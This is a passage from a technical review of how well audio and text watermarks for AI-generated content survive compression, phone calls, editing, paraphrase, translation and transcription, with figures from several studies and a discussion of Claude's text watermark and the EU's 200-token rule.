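The separate detection scores also make up for the short message. An unmarked recording would match all 16 bits by chance once in 65,536 times, so matching bits alone could not get the false positive rate down to the one in a million common in image tests.

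WavMark, another open system, doesn't score each sample. It puts 32 bits into each second of audio, 16 for the payload and 16 for a fixed pattern that marks where the payload begins. Trimming a clip can shift where each second starts, so the detector tries many positions until it finds the pattern. In tests for *CochlearMark* (Liu, Nikolic and Cernak, 2026), this search took 4.6 seconds of computing per second of audio on a desktop processor, while AudioSeal's detector took 0.02 seconds. WavMark also can't handle clips shorter than a second.

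Timbre Watermarking, a third system, encodes a 10-bit message by changing the strengths of frequencies, and repeats the message throughout the recording. Its detector averages its readings over time, so it depends less on any one moment.

The studies described here did not test the audio version of SynthID, which Google and OpenAI use. The results show what is hard for audio watermarks in general, but not how often SynthID fails.

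### MP3, AAC and Opus

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested AudioSeal and WavMark on 1,000 speech recordings at a false positive rate of 1%. The detectors found both watermarks in every recording after compression at 32 and 64 kilobits per second (kbps) with either MP3 or Opus, a codec that many messaging and calling apps use.

The systems differ more under much harsher compression. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) compressed speech to an 8 kbps MP3. Their scores imply that the detectors still found AudioSeal in about 76% of recordings and Timbre in about 80%, but WavMark in none. In audio too, reading a payload is harder than detecting a watermark. WavMark's developers reported that up to 2.4% of bits were wrong after MP3 compression at 64 kbps. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a 16-bit identifier would be read without error only about two-thirds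 of the time.

In an earlier benchmark, AudioMarkBench, watermarks survived Opus much less well. *Safety and Robustness of Audio Watermarking* (Guo, 2025) reports that the benchmark tested AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre on 40,000 recordings. Opus made the detectors miss many watermarks at settings where the speech still sounded good.

Differences in how the thresholds were set may explain much of the disagreement. Guo set each threshold on undistorted recordings and used it unchanged on the distorted ones. Juvela and O'Reilly and colleagues set a new threshold after each kind of distortion. As with images, this can make a watermark look more robust than it would be in use.

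A watermark that survives MP3 may not survive AAC, the usual soundtrack format in phone videos. In *Ultrasound Watermark*, Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a watermark on speech that had been through both codecs at 128 kbps. Their detector found it in 93% of recordings after MP3 and in 1% after AAC. Their watermark is unusual, so this gap may not apply to AudioSeal.

### Phone calls

A traditional phone line carries frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz. The standard codec, G.711, takes 8,000 samples per second, so it can't represent anything above 4,000 hertz. Any part of a watermark at higher frequencies disappears, however good the connection is.

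When Juvela removed everything above 4,000 hertz, detectors still found the AudioSeal and WavMark watermarks in every recording. Chernin and Fetaya resampled speech to 8,000 samples per second and back to its original rate, and also found practically every watermark from AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre. When they removed everything above 2,000 hertz, WavMark failed completely but AudioSeal was unaffected. Designers can also target the telephone range, as Liu and colleagues did by placing their watermark between 300 and 2,500 hertz.

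Hao and colleagues came closer to testing real phone calls. Their system marks genuine callers instead of AI voices. The caller's phone emits ultrasound, measures how it reflects off the moving mouth, and uses the result to mark the outgoing speech. The table shows how well this watermark survived several call codecs.

| Codec | Bitrate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
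| None | – | 98% | 19% |
| G.711 | 64 kbps | 98% | 19% |
| Opus | 96 kbps | 97% | 20% |
| G.722 | 64 kbps | 45% | 6% |
| Opus | 48 kbps | 8% | 50% |
| Speex | 16 kbps | 6% | 1% |

After Opus compression at 48 kbps, the detector flagged unmarked speech more often than marked speech. Detection may be worse on an ordinary phone line than the good G.711 result suggests, because phone lines largely remove frequencies below 300 hertz and a G.711 encoder alone does not. In a separate test, removing those frequencies cut detection from 93% to 29%.

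In an eight-day trial, five people used the system on phones connected by a live internet call, and the watermark was detectable for every participant every day. The researchers ran their own apps at both ends of the call. *CallShield* (2026), which proposes a 16-bit watermark for calls, reports high bit accuracy, but only under simulated distortions.

No one appears to have published a test of watermarked AI speech sent through a phone carrier's network. A phone call can pass through several codecs if the two phones use different ones, and it can lose packets. A watermark that survives each codec separately may therefore not survive the whole call.

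Because the system that Hao and colleagues propose watermarks genuine callers, losing the watermark may make a real caller look like an impostor, rather than let an AI voice pass as human.

### Noise suppression, speed and pitch

Calling apps try to remove background noise, often with a neural network trained to produce clean speech. A watermark is faint and isn't part of normal speech, so the network tends to remove it as well.

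O'Reilly and colleagues measured this on 200 five-second excerpts. The table shows true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%, with a separate threshold for each change to the audio. MaskMark is an earlier watermark by O'Reilly's group.

| Handling | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre | MaskMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint background noise | 100% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
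| The same noise, then suppression | 4% | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| Different speed | 15% | 0% | 27% | 100% |
| Different pitch, same length | 4% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Different length, same pitch | 35% | 44% | 100% | 100% |

The noise alone did not harm three of the four watermarks, so the suppression must have removed them. The speech stayed clear enough for transcription software to get about 99% of the characters right.

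This kind of loss is avoidable. Chernin and Fetaya used other noise suppressors on noisier speech, and their scores imply a detection rate of about 4% for AudioSeal, 77% for a newer watermark called AWARE, and 99% for their own, CRAW.

Phones usually apply noise suppression to the sound from the microphone, so a synthetic voice played from a nearby loudspeaker would go through it, but a voice that software feeds directly into the call might not.

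Speed and pitch changes misalign an audio watermark, much as cropping misaligns one in a picture. Playing a recording 5% faster raises a 1,000-hertz component to 1,050 hertz and shortens a one-second pattern to about 0.95 seconds. A detector that looks for the pattern at its original frequency and length can miss it even when it is nearly intact. People make such changes when they fit a voiceover to a clip or post a sped-up song. MaskMark's perfect results show that a watermark can be designed to survive them, although its own developers ran the test.

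### The 2025 systematic evaluation

Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, made a much broader comparison. They surveyed 22 audio watermarks and tested nine that had public code. They used 22 types of distortion in 109 configurations, covering digital edits, re-recording and regeneration by AI, and processed more than 200,000 recordings of speech and singing. None of the nine watermarks withstood all the distortions.

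Changing the pitch damaged the watermarks more than any other digital edit. It reduced bit accuracy below 60% for all nine, where guessing would give 50%, while the sound quality stayed high. Stretching the recording defeated most systems, but Timbre, WavMark and an older method called Patchwork kept more than 80% of their bits. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how these three repeat their patterns over time. Most systems withstood the loss of low frequencies better than the loss of high ones.

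Timbre did best overall, but mainly on speech. On singing, it got only 65% of the bits right before any distortion.

Wen and colleagues were trying to defeat the watermarks, so they made the distortions as strong as possible while keeping the sound acceptable. Everyday edits may be milder, so the results may not fully apply to ordinary handling. A difference in distortion strength may also be why WavMark fails their MP3 test but passes Juvela's.

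They also counted a watermark as surviving if more than 80% of its bits were correct. For a 16-bit payload, that means at least 13 correct bits, which about 1% of unmarked recordings would reach by chance. AudioSeal's separate detection scores don't affect whether it passes this test. For example, Wen and colleagues class AudioSeal as vulnerable to cutting, but it did well when Chernin and Fetaya removed 95% of a recording from the middle or end. It failed in their test too when they removed the same amount from the beginning.

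### From a loudspeaker into a microphone

When somebody records a voice message as it plays aloud, the microphone also picks up the loudspeaker's distortion, echoes from the walls and noise in the room. The recording device may then suppress noise and compress the audio.

Wen and colleagues played marked speech through a laptop's loudspeaker and recorded it with the laptop's microphone at three distances. At half a metre, WavMark's detector found its watermark every time, and Timbre and Patchwork also kept more than 80% of their bits. At 2.5 metres only Timbre kept that many, and at five metres none of the nine watermarks did. AudioSeal's detection rate was below 0.1% even at half a metre. Changing the microphone or loudspeaker had little effect, though most of the watermarks had already failed with the first setup.

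The test used only five recordings for each watermark. A watermark that survives 55% of the time would still survive in all five about one time in 20, so WavMark's perfect score is weak evidence of reliability. AudioSeal's near-total failure is harder to explain by chance.

AudioSeal survives simulated echoes much better than real re-recording. O'Reilly and colleagues detected it in 96% of recordings with artificial reverberation, and Juvela in 82%. Real playback damages the audio in other ways besides adding echoes, which probably explains part of the gap. A company that tests only simulated reverberation could therefore greatly overestimate how well its watermark survives re-recording.

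Designers can train watermarks for re-recording. Wen and colleagues describe DeAR, a 2023 watermark trained with room echoes, filtering and noise to imitate re-recording, but they did not include it among the nine watermarks they tested.

### Differences between speakers

AudioMarkBench also compared groups of speakers, using 20,000 recordings in 25 languages, half of women and half of men. After random noise was added, the detectors for all three systems missed more watermarks in women's voices than in men's. Guo found similar gaps after Opus and the neural codec EnCodec, but not after most other changes.

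The gap under noise is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.0000024). But with 10,000 recordings of each sex, even a difference of a few percentage points would be statistically significant, so the *p*-value doesn't show that the gap is large.

The results also varied by language. Detectors missed relatively few watermarks in Georgian speech after noise was added. In Esperanto, they missed fewer than usual with AudioSeal but more than usual with WavMark. Guo found no consistent difference between age groups, from teenagers to people in their forties. Many other tests use English audiobooks, so their detection rates may not hold for other voices and languages.

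### Neural codecs

A conventional codec stores a rounded version of the original sound. A neural codec stores a description from which a neural network makes new sound, in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers.
2. The codec finds the most similar entry in a learned table, called a codebook. It then describes the remaining error with an entry from a second codebook, and so on.
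3. It stores or sends only the positions of these entries, known as tokens.
4. A decoder network synthesises a new waveform from the tokens.

Juvela used a version of one such codec, DAC, that splits each second of sound into 75 stretches and encodes each stretch by choosing one entry from each of 32 codebooks. Each codebook has 1,024 entries, so each choice takes 10 bits and a second of sound takes 75 × 32 × 10 = 24,000 bits. Mimi, a newer codec, can use about 1,100 bits per second. A watermark survives only if it changes which entries the codec chooses and the decoder turns that difference back into sound. With so few bits available, a signal that listeners can't hear is unlikely to survive.

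The table shows the true positive rates that Juvela measured at a false positive rate of 1%, so a detector that scores about 1% did no better than chance. The last column is for Juvela's own watermark.

| Neural codec | Bitrate | AudioSeal | WavMark | Trained with Mimi and SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 12 kbps | 99% | 3% | 98% |
| DAC | 8 kbps | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| EnCodec | 6 kbps | 63% | 1% | 98% |
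| SpeechTokenizer | 4 kbps | 2% | 2% | 63% |
| NanoCodec | 1.9 kbps | 1% | 0% | 77% |
| Mimi | 1.1 kbps | 1% | 0% | 84% |
| SNAC | 1 kbps | 1% | 1% | 80% |

AudioSeal's training included EnCodec, which probably helps explain its good results at higher bitrates. O'Reilly and colleagues found the same divide across eight neural codecs, with AudioSeal surviving three perfectly and almost never surviving the other five.

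However, they never detected WavMark after DAC, while Juvela detected it 99% of the time. Juvela gave the detector the start time of each marked second, so it didn't have to search for the pattern. A real checker wouldn't have this information, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

AudioSeal's 63% after EnCodec at 6 kbps may also overstate how well it would work in practice. Chernin and Fetaya's score for the same codec and bitrate implies only about 8%. They set the threshold on undistorted speech, as a real checker would have to, but they judged AudioSeal by its message bits instead of its detection scores, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

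It is unclear how much everyday audio already goes through neural codecs. These codecs suit calls over poor connections, and *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that speech generators also use codec tokens. An AI tool that edits or translates a recording could therefore replace the waveform even if nobody chose to compress it.

Voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like another speaker, replaces the waveform too. Wen and colleagues found that it reduced the watermarks they tested to about 50% bit accuracy. Text-to-speech generates new audio from the words, so its output normally has no watermark from the original recording. However, a speech generator trained on recordings with Timbre's watermark reproduced the watermark almost perfectly in its own output.

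### Watermarks trained with neural codecs

Several designs from 2026 include neural codecs in training. Juvela passed marked and unmarked speech through a codec before the detector, so the system had to learn a watermark that the codec would reproduce. Training with EnCodec alone gave 99.7% detection after EnCodec, but only 2% after SpeechTokenizer and 21% on speech that had not been through a codec. The detector had evidently learned to recognise the watermark mainly in the form EnCodec gave it.

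Training with both Mimi and SNAC worked much better. These codecs keep so little information that the watermark has to become part of what they preserve. Juvela suggests this is why it also survives codecs that were not used in training. In a listening test with 26 people, the watermarked speech sounded about as good as the original.

The gains came with weaker detection under other distortions. Juvela's detector found the watermark in only 25% of recordings with reverberation and 69% of those without high frequencies, compared with 82% and 100% for AudioSeal. Detection also fell with each additional neural codec, to 51% after two randomly chosen codecs and 22% after three.

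CRAW starts from Timbre and adds several kinds of distortion to the training, including a neural codec called FACodec. This made the watermark far more robust but the audio clearly worse. Its score on PESQ, a standard estimate of speech quality, fell from 4.02 to 3.06, where a score above 4 means the audio sounds nearly the same as the original. Chernin and Fetaya recovered the quality in two stages. They first let the detector give more weight to the moments where the watermark was clearest, which raised the score to 3.58. They then removed the watermark from the 10% of the sound where it did the most harm, which raised the score to 4.09.

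The second change weakened the watermark, so they repeated each of its 10 payload bits three times, which slightly reduced quality. Their final scores imply detection rates of about 98% after EnCodec at 6 kbps and 71% after TiCodec. Neither codec was used in training. The best rival reached about 15% after EnCodec. They did not test re-recording or reverberation, which Juvela's watermark usually failed to survive.

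Other researchers put the watermark into a codec's internal representation of the sound. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) changes EnCodec's internal values before the decoder produces the waveform. The watermark was fairly robust to EnCodec even without training on EnCodec's compression, and such training made it more robust. *NeuMark* (2026) similarly spreads a 16-bit message across SpeechTokenizer's tokens.

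These methods have to pass the speech through the codec once just to add the watermark. Brulec and colleagues found that much of the loss in sound quality came from EnCodec itself. This loss matters less for a generator that already produces speech through such a codec, because its listeners hear the decoder's output anyway.

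## Text watermarks after copying, editing, translation and transcription

A watermark in the wording of a text is carried by a language model's choices between words that would work about equally well, so copying and pasting preserves it completely. Editing weakens it, and translation normally destroys it. A transcript of a synthetic voice can keep a watermark in the wording but loses any in the sound.

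### Green lists

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, describes the green-list method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 and many later schemes build on. For each new token, the software takes three steps:

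1. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. With the generator's output, it splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary, γ, can be a half.
3. It raises the probabilities of the green tokens, and the model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The model can still produce red tokens, because banning them would sometimes rule out a word the sentence needs, such as "the". The lists change at every step, so no particular word becomes noticeably common.

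A checker needs the key and the model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, but not the model itself. The detector rebuilds the lists at each position and counts the green tokens. It then computes a score:

*z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))*

Here *T* is the number of tokens checked and *g* is the number of green ones. The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count in unmarked text. In Puccetti's example, a marked passage about a turtle has 72 green tokens out of 100. With γ = 0.5, *z* is 22/5 = 4.4, which unmarked text would reach about five times in a million. An unmarked passage has 51 green tokens out of 91, so its *z* is 1.15.

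### A 200-token example

Suppose a marked text of 200 tokens is 65% green. It has 130 green tokens where chance would give 100, so *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. If somebody then edits the text until half its tokens are no more likely than chance to be green, the expected number of green tokens drops to 115 and *z* to about 2.1.

A longer text can make up for the loss. The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of length, so doubling *z* takes four times as much text. The edited version would need 800 tokens to get back to a *z* of 4.2.

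Individual texts vary around these averages. The table shows how often each 200-token version would pass at three thresholds, if the tokens are independent.

| False positive rate | *z* needed | Unedited text detected | Half the tokens back at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 98% | 41% |
| About 1 in 30,000 | 4.0 | 59% | 3% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 30% | 0.4% |

Most research on text watermarks uses the 1% threshold, but Puccetti notes that a company with heavy traffic may want to wrongly flag fewer than one human text in a million. Detecting 95% of texts at that stricter threshold would require about 450 tokens for the unedited version and about 1,800 for the edited one.

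### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, doesn't favour green tokens directly. It draws several candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities and has them compete. With three lists, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The software draws eight candidates. A likely word can come up several times.
2. The secret key and the preceding tokens determine three independent green lists.
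3. The software pairs the candidates. If only one word in a pair is on the first green list, that word wins. Otherwise chance decides. Four candidates remain.
4. The four compete in pairs on the second list, and the last two compete on the third. The winner becomes the next token.

If two competing words differ, at least one is green three times out of four, so the winner is green that often. If they are the same word, the winner is green only half the time, as in unmarked text. Where "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, half of the first-round pairs contain the same word twice, so the winner is green 62.5% of the time on average.

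Factual text carries a weaker watermark because it often leaves little choice of next word. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". All eight candidates in the tournament would be the same word, so choosing between them would leave no evidence of a watermark. Code often has the same problem, although its comments allow some freedom in wording.

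The detector rebuilds all three lists for every token and checks whether the text's tokens are green more often than they would be by chance. Each token provides up to three pieces of evidence, but later rounds add less because the remaining candidates are more often the same word.

Before anybody knows the lists, each of the eight draws has the same chance of winning, so averaged over many lists, a word appears as often as it would without the watermark. The original green-list method changes these frequencies, which can affect the quality of the text. Both methods rebuild their lists from neighbouring tokens, so editing a word also spoils the evidence in the words after it.

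### Hidden characters

A different kind of mark consists of characters that have no visible width. Two such characters could stand for 0 and 1, and a row of them between two ordinary letters could encode a message. The C2PA specification describes how to embed a whole manifest in plain text with such characters.

A mark made of invisible characters can hold an exact message and works in very short texts, which a statistical watermark can't do. But it survives copying only if every program involved keeps those characters. A web form or file converter that cleans up unusual characters will drop them without changing how the text looks. Printing, retyping, reading aloud and taking a screenshot always remove them. Puccetti considers these marks early-stage and easy to remove.

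A manifest embedded in plain text stops matching it if somebody corrects even a comma, because the manifest's hash covers the exact text. Ordinary metadata in a PDF or Word file does not carry over when somebody copies a paragraph out of the document.

### Why scattered edits do the most damage

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended basing each green list on the four previous tokens. Changing one token then affects up to five tests: the test of that token and the tests of the next four, which are green only by chance because the detector rebuilds the wrong lists for them.

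If an editor alters a share *w* of the tokens at random, a token still provides evidence only when it and the four before it are unchanged, so about (1 − *w*)⁵ of the signal remains. The table compares this share with those for a scheme that uses only the previous token and a scheme with a single fixed list.

| Tokens altered | Signal left, four previous tokens | Signal left, one previous token | Signal left, fixed list | Text needed to recover, four previous tokens |
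|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 1.1 times as much |
| 5% | 77% | 90% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 59% | 81% | 90% | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 33% | 64% | 80% | 9.3 times |
| 50% | 3% | 25% | 50% | About 1,000 times |

A fixed list survives editing best, but it is easier for outsiders to work out from samples of marked text and then imitate. Puccetti describes this as a general conflict in which the more editing a text watermark tolerates, the more easily someone can change a marked text's meaning and still have it attributed to the AI company.

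The formula assumes that edits are scattered. Ten isolated changes in a 200-token text can spoil 50 tests, while ten changes in a row spoil only 14. Rewriting one whole sentence can therefore damage the watermark less than changing single words throughout the text.

Cutting text damages its watermark much less than cropping an image damages an image watermark. The detector realigns within four tokens of a deleted sentence, and an excerpt loses only the evidence at its start. Excerpts are harder to detect mainly because they are short. Fifty tokens from the 65% example would give an average *z* of 2.1.

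Mixing marked text with human writing also dilutes the evidence. If somebody puts the 200 marked tokens into a document with 600 tokens of their own, the *z* for the whole document drops from 4.2 to 2.1. Checking the marked passage by itself would restore the original score, but a detector that searches many passages needs a stricter threshold, as it does when searching short stretches of video.

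Some changes come from software rather than an editor. A word processor may turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, and a spelling checker may change "colour" to "color". Readers hardly notice these changes, but they alter the tokens that a detector checks. A detector can avoid some of the resulting signal loss by standardising punctuation first, provided the marking software did the same.

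### What the Commission's study measured

Puccetti used MarkLLM, an open toolkit, to test six watermarks on text from two fairly small language models, OPT 1.3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, with OPT first and Llama second. The last column gives the results after software replaced half the words with synonyms.

| Watermark | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | Half the words replaced |
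|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, the original green-list method | 100%, 100% | 92%, 96% | 75.5%, 86% |
| Unigram, with one fixed list | 100%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 99.5%, 89.5% |
| EWD, which adapts to how predictable each word is | 100%, 99% | 96%, 96% | 84.5%, 76.5% |
| SWEET, designed for code | 100%, 99% | 91%, 88% | 75%, 59.5% |
| SIR, with lists based on meaning | 98%, 98% | 87%, 83% | 82%, 58.5% |
| XSIR, a version of SIR designed for translation | 96%, 96% | 85%, 84% | 55.5%, 48% |

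Unedited text of 200 tokens was easy to detect with all six. At 50 tokens, detection fell by up to 15 percentage points. Puccetti found in earlier studies that performance drops sharply below about 30 tokens and changes little above 150.

The original method's detection rates after synonym replacement are surprisingly high. With lists based on the four previous tokens, only 3% of the signal should remain, and detection would be close to chance. The tested version probably used fewer previous tokens, and the software may have found no usable synonym for some words. These rates therefore don't apply to a watermark whose lists depend on more previous tokens.

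Unigram did best on both models, as the formula predicts for a fixed list. The two meaning-based schemes did worse than one might expect, since replacing a word with a synonym should change the meaning little. XSIR came last, although its designers built it to survive translation.

Puccetti presents all these numbers as illustrations, not as a full evaluation. He didn't test SynthID-Text. He describes it as more robust than the original green-list method because it checks several lists, but he gives no measurement. Extra lists provide more evidence per token, so a text can lose more of its signal before detection fails, but they don't reduce the share of the signal that each edit destroys.

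Another design, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, avoids much of the problem with neighbouring words by tying the model's random choices to a secret sequence instead of recomputing lists from the preceding text. According to Puccetti, the team reliably detected watermarked passages of only 35 tokens, even after random edits replaced up to half of the tokens. The result depended heavily on how much freedom the model had in choosing its words.

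### Paraphrase, summary and translation

Paraphrasing changes words and their order, so it breaks up the short runs of words that the detector needs. Puccetti reports two findings that seem to conflict. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that paraphrasing wasn't overly destructive, because it often leaves long enough runs unchanged. Krishna and colleagues showed that a watermark can disappear when a second AI system paraphrases the text.

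The length of the text may explain part of the difference. Suppose a paraphrase of the 65% example leaves 20% of the tokens with all four preceding tokens intact. A 200-token paragraph would then have an average *z* of 0.8, which looks like unmarked text. The average *z* would reach 4 at about 4,400 tokens, so a checker could miss a paraphrased paragraph but still detect a paraphrased book chapter.

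A summary carries less evidence of a watermark because it is both reworded and shorter. A marked article of 1,000 tokens that is 65% green would have a *z* of about 9.5. A 100-token summary made entirely of copied sentences would have a *z* of 3 at best. If only 30% of the summary's tokens kept their original context, *z* would drop to 0.9.

Translation replaces almost every token. Names and numbers may stay the same, but the words before them change, so a detector that relies on neighbouring tokens has almost no usable signal. Translating the text back restores some common phrases, but most of the word choices are new. XSIR bases its lists on the meaning of the preceding text, which a translation should preserve. Its losses from synonym substitution alone suggest that this is hard to do reliably.

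An AI tool that rewrites a text can also add its own watermark. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word. If somebody uses Claude to translate an article that ChatGPT wrote, OpenAI's watermark will probably be lost and Anthropic's will appear. OpenAI's detector would then find nothing, while someone with only Anthropic's detector would find the watermark but couldn't tell whether a person, Claude or another company's model wrote the original.

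### From speech back to text

Many podcasts and videos now use a synthetic voice to read a script written by a language model. The text and the audio can each carry a watermark. The text watermark can reach a transcript if the voice software reads the script faithfully and the speech recognition software transcribes the words correctly.

If the transcript has random errors in 5% of its tokens, a watermark based on the four previous tokens keeps about 77% of its signal. The *z* score in the 200-token example would fall from 4.2 to 3.3. A transcript of about 330 tokens (250 English words, or less than two minutes of ordinary speech) would bring it back to 4.2.

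Results for real transcripts can be above or below this estimate. Recognition errors tend to cluster around names and noisy moments, which damages the watermark less than scattered errors would. But even a correct transcript can have different tokens from the script, such as "25" instead of "twenty-five" or a full stop instead of a semicolon. Some transcription services also use a language model to tidy the transcript, which amounts to light paraphrasing and may add another watermark.

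Direct tests of this route appear to be few. Chu, Chen and Lu (2026), in *SSTMark*, carried one out while developing a watermark for speech. Their system works in four steps:

1. It transcribes speech from an AI voice model.
2. It gives each word a secret bit, 0 or 1, which depends on a key, the word and the word before it. It then replaces some of the words that have a 0 with synonyms that have a 1.
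3. A synthetic voice reads the new text aloud.
4. To check a recording, the detector transcribes it again and tests whether 1s are too common, using the same *z* formula as for green lists.

The researchers limited each text to 200 tokens, which gave recordings of about 40 seconds on average. They set the thresholds using 1,000 unmarked recordings and kept the same thresholds for altered recordings. The table compares their results with those for two watermarks embedded in the audio itself, at a false positive rate of 1%.

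| Change to the recording | SSTMark (in the wording) | AudioSeal | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise as strong as the speech | 88% | 0% | 4% |
| Played 1.5 times as fast | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| MP3 at 16 kbps | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus at 16 kbps | 91% | 0.1% | 100% |
| SoundStream, a neural codec, at a low setting | 89% | 32% | 3% |

The mark in the wording was the weakest of the three on clean recordings, but hardly any of the changes to the sound weakened it further. As long as the recognition software transcribed the words correctly, the detector had nearly the same evidence. Chu and colleagues suggest that the detector misses some clean recordings because their texts are too short to hold a strong enough mark, and they name short recordings as the main thing to improve.

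Detection rates were somewhat lower with other software. With a different synthetic voice, the detector found the mark in 86% of unaltered recordings and in an average of 83% to 85% of altered ones. With a different speech recogniser, the averages were 84% to 85%.

The SSTMark experiment was a fairly easy test of transcription. The watermark depends on only one preceding word, so a 5% error rate would leave about 90% of its signal instead of 77%. The recordings were of clear synthetic speech, without interruptions or overlapping speakers. SSTMark also changes the wording of a finished text, which SynthID-Text doesn't do. The experiment therefore shows that a watermark in wording can survive being spoken and transcribed, but it didn't measure detection rates for Claude's or Gemini's text.

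### Screenshots of text

People often share a chatbot's answer as a screenshot. To check the wording, somebody has to retype the text or extract it with optical character recognition (OCR). Hidden characters and file metadata can't survive this process, but the choice of words can.

The (1 − *w*)⁵ estimate also applies to OCR errors. If the software misreads 1% of characters at random, about 5% of five-letter words will contain an error, which again leaves 77% of the signal. At one error in 1,000 characters, which is more realistic for a sharp screenshot, about 98% would remain. A blurred photo of a printed page could leave far less. These are calculated figures that a test with SynthID-Text would have to confirm.

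Layout can cause further errors. Hyphens at line ends split words, and the software may read across two columns instead of down each one. This would spoil a large part of the text, because the text would jump between columns at every line. Reading long columns in the wrong order is fairly harmless, since each jump affects only a few tokens. A screenshot also contains menus, names and timestamps, which dilute the marked text in the same way as human writing. A checker can repair most of these problems by comparing the result with the picture before running the detector.

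Asking a chatbot to copy out the text exactly shouldn't add much of a new watermark, because the model has no choice of words for the watermark to influence. If the chatbot also improves the phrasing, the original watermark gets weaker and the chatbot's own may appear.

### Anthropic's marking of Claude's text

Anthropic announced text watermarks for Claude in August 2026, starting with models launched in the EU on or after 2 August. By early December it had extended them to many older models. Its support page lists the current Fable, Mythos, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, and older ones back to Opus 3. The watermark applies in Anthropic's apps, its coding tool Claude Code and its API, and when customers use supported models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

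Text from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a very low temperature makes a model choose the most likely word almost every time, which would leave few random choices for a watermark to use. Text from such a model could test negative even if nobody had edited it, and a checker couldn't see that the settings were the cause.

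Anthropic expects Claude's text watermark to partly survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. It publishes no detection rates for lightly edited or fully rewritten text, or for excerpts, paraphrases or transcripts, so outsiders can't tell how much editing the watermark survives.

According to the company, a positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The mark contains no information about the user. When Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a human text, it may change too few words for the mark to be detectable.

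Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that communications teams that use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could end up with an AI signature on them. The concern is well founded for translation, because Claude chooses all the words. It is much weaker for proofreading, and formatting alone should leave almost no mark. The common request to "make this read better" falls between these cases, and could produce a detectable mark on a text whose ideas and structure are entirely human.

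The law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed the change by updating its help pages, and that the text carried no visible label and users could not turn the watermark off. In a longer explanation published on 14 August, Anthropic said its tests had found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's writing. It also cited Google's experiment with Gemini users, whose ratings of marked and unmarked answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

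Most readers can't check a text for Claude's mark themselves. Anthropic offers its detector as a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some companies that must verify the marks on their own output also have access.

### The EU's 200-token rule

The EU's Code of Practice exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the duty applies above that limit even though detection may be less reliable for shorter texts.

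The 200-token limit is a reasonable compromise, but detection doesn't suddenly become reliable at that length. In Puccetti's tests, most marks were still detectable at 50 tokens with a false positive rate of 1%. In the 65% example, a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million would miss 70% of unedited 200-token texts. The useful minimum depends on the strength of the mark, the kind of text and the false positive rate a checker can accept.

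The rule is based on the length of the AI system's full output, but readers often see only part of it. A company can correctly mark a 1,000-token answer, and a user can then post three sentences from it that are too short to test. Many chatbot replies are also shorter than 200 tokens. A negative result for a short post is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code also gives only specialists access to less reliable checks, including watermark detection in free-form text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a standard way to pass a query to the right company. Until then, someone with a text of unknown origin may have to try one detector after another.

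## Forensic detectors on compressed and reposted media

Forensic detectors look for traces that AI generation leaves by accident, so they need no cooperation from the company whose AI made a file. They can flag output from tools that add no watermark or metadata, and files that have lost them. But nobody designed these traces to survive compression. After a single upload to Facebook, one published detector missed nearly every AI image and another flagged more than half of the real photographs as AI-generated, though the best detectors kept most of their accuracy.

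### What the detectors look for

Many image generators work on a coarse grid and enlarge it in steps, computing new pixels from their neighbours. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) explains that in pictures from GANs, an older type of generator, these steps leave a regular, grid-like pattern in the frequency spectrum. Diffusion models leave different traces, which vary more from one model to the next. A detector can therefore miss even uncompressed pictures from an unfamiliar generator.

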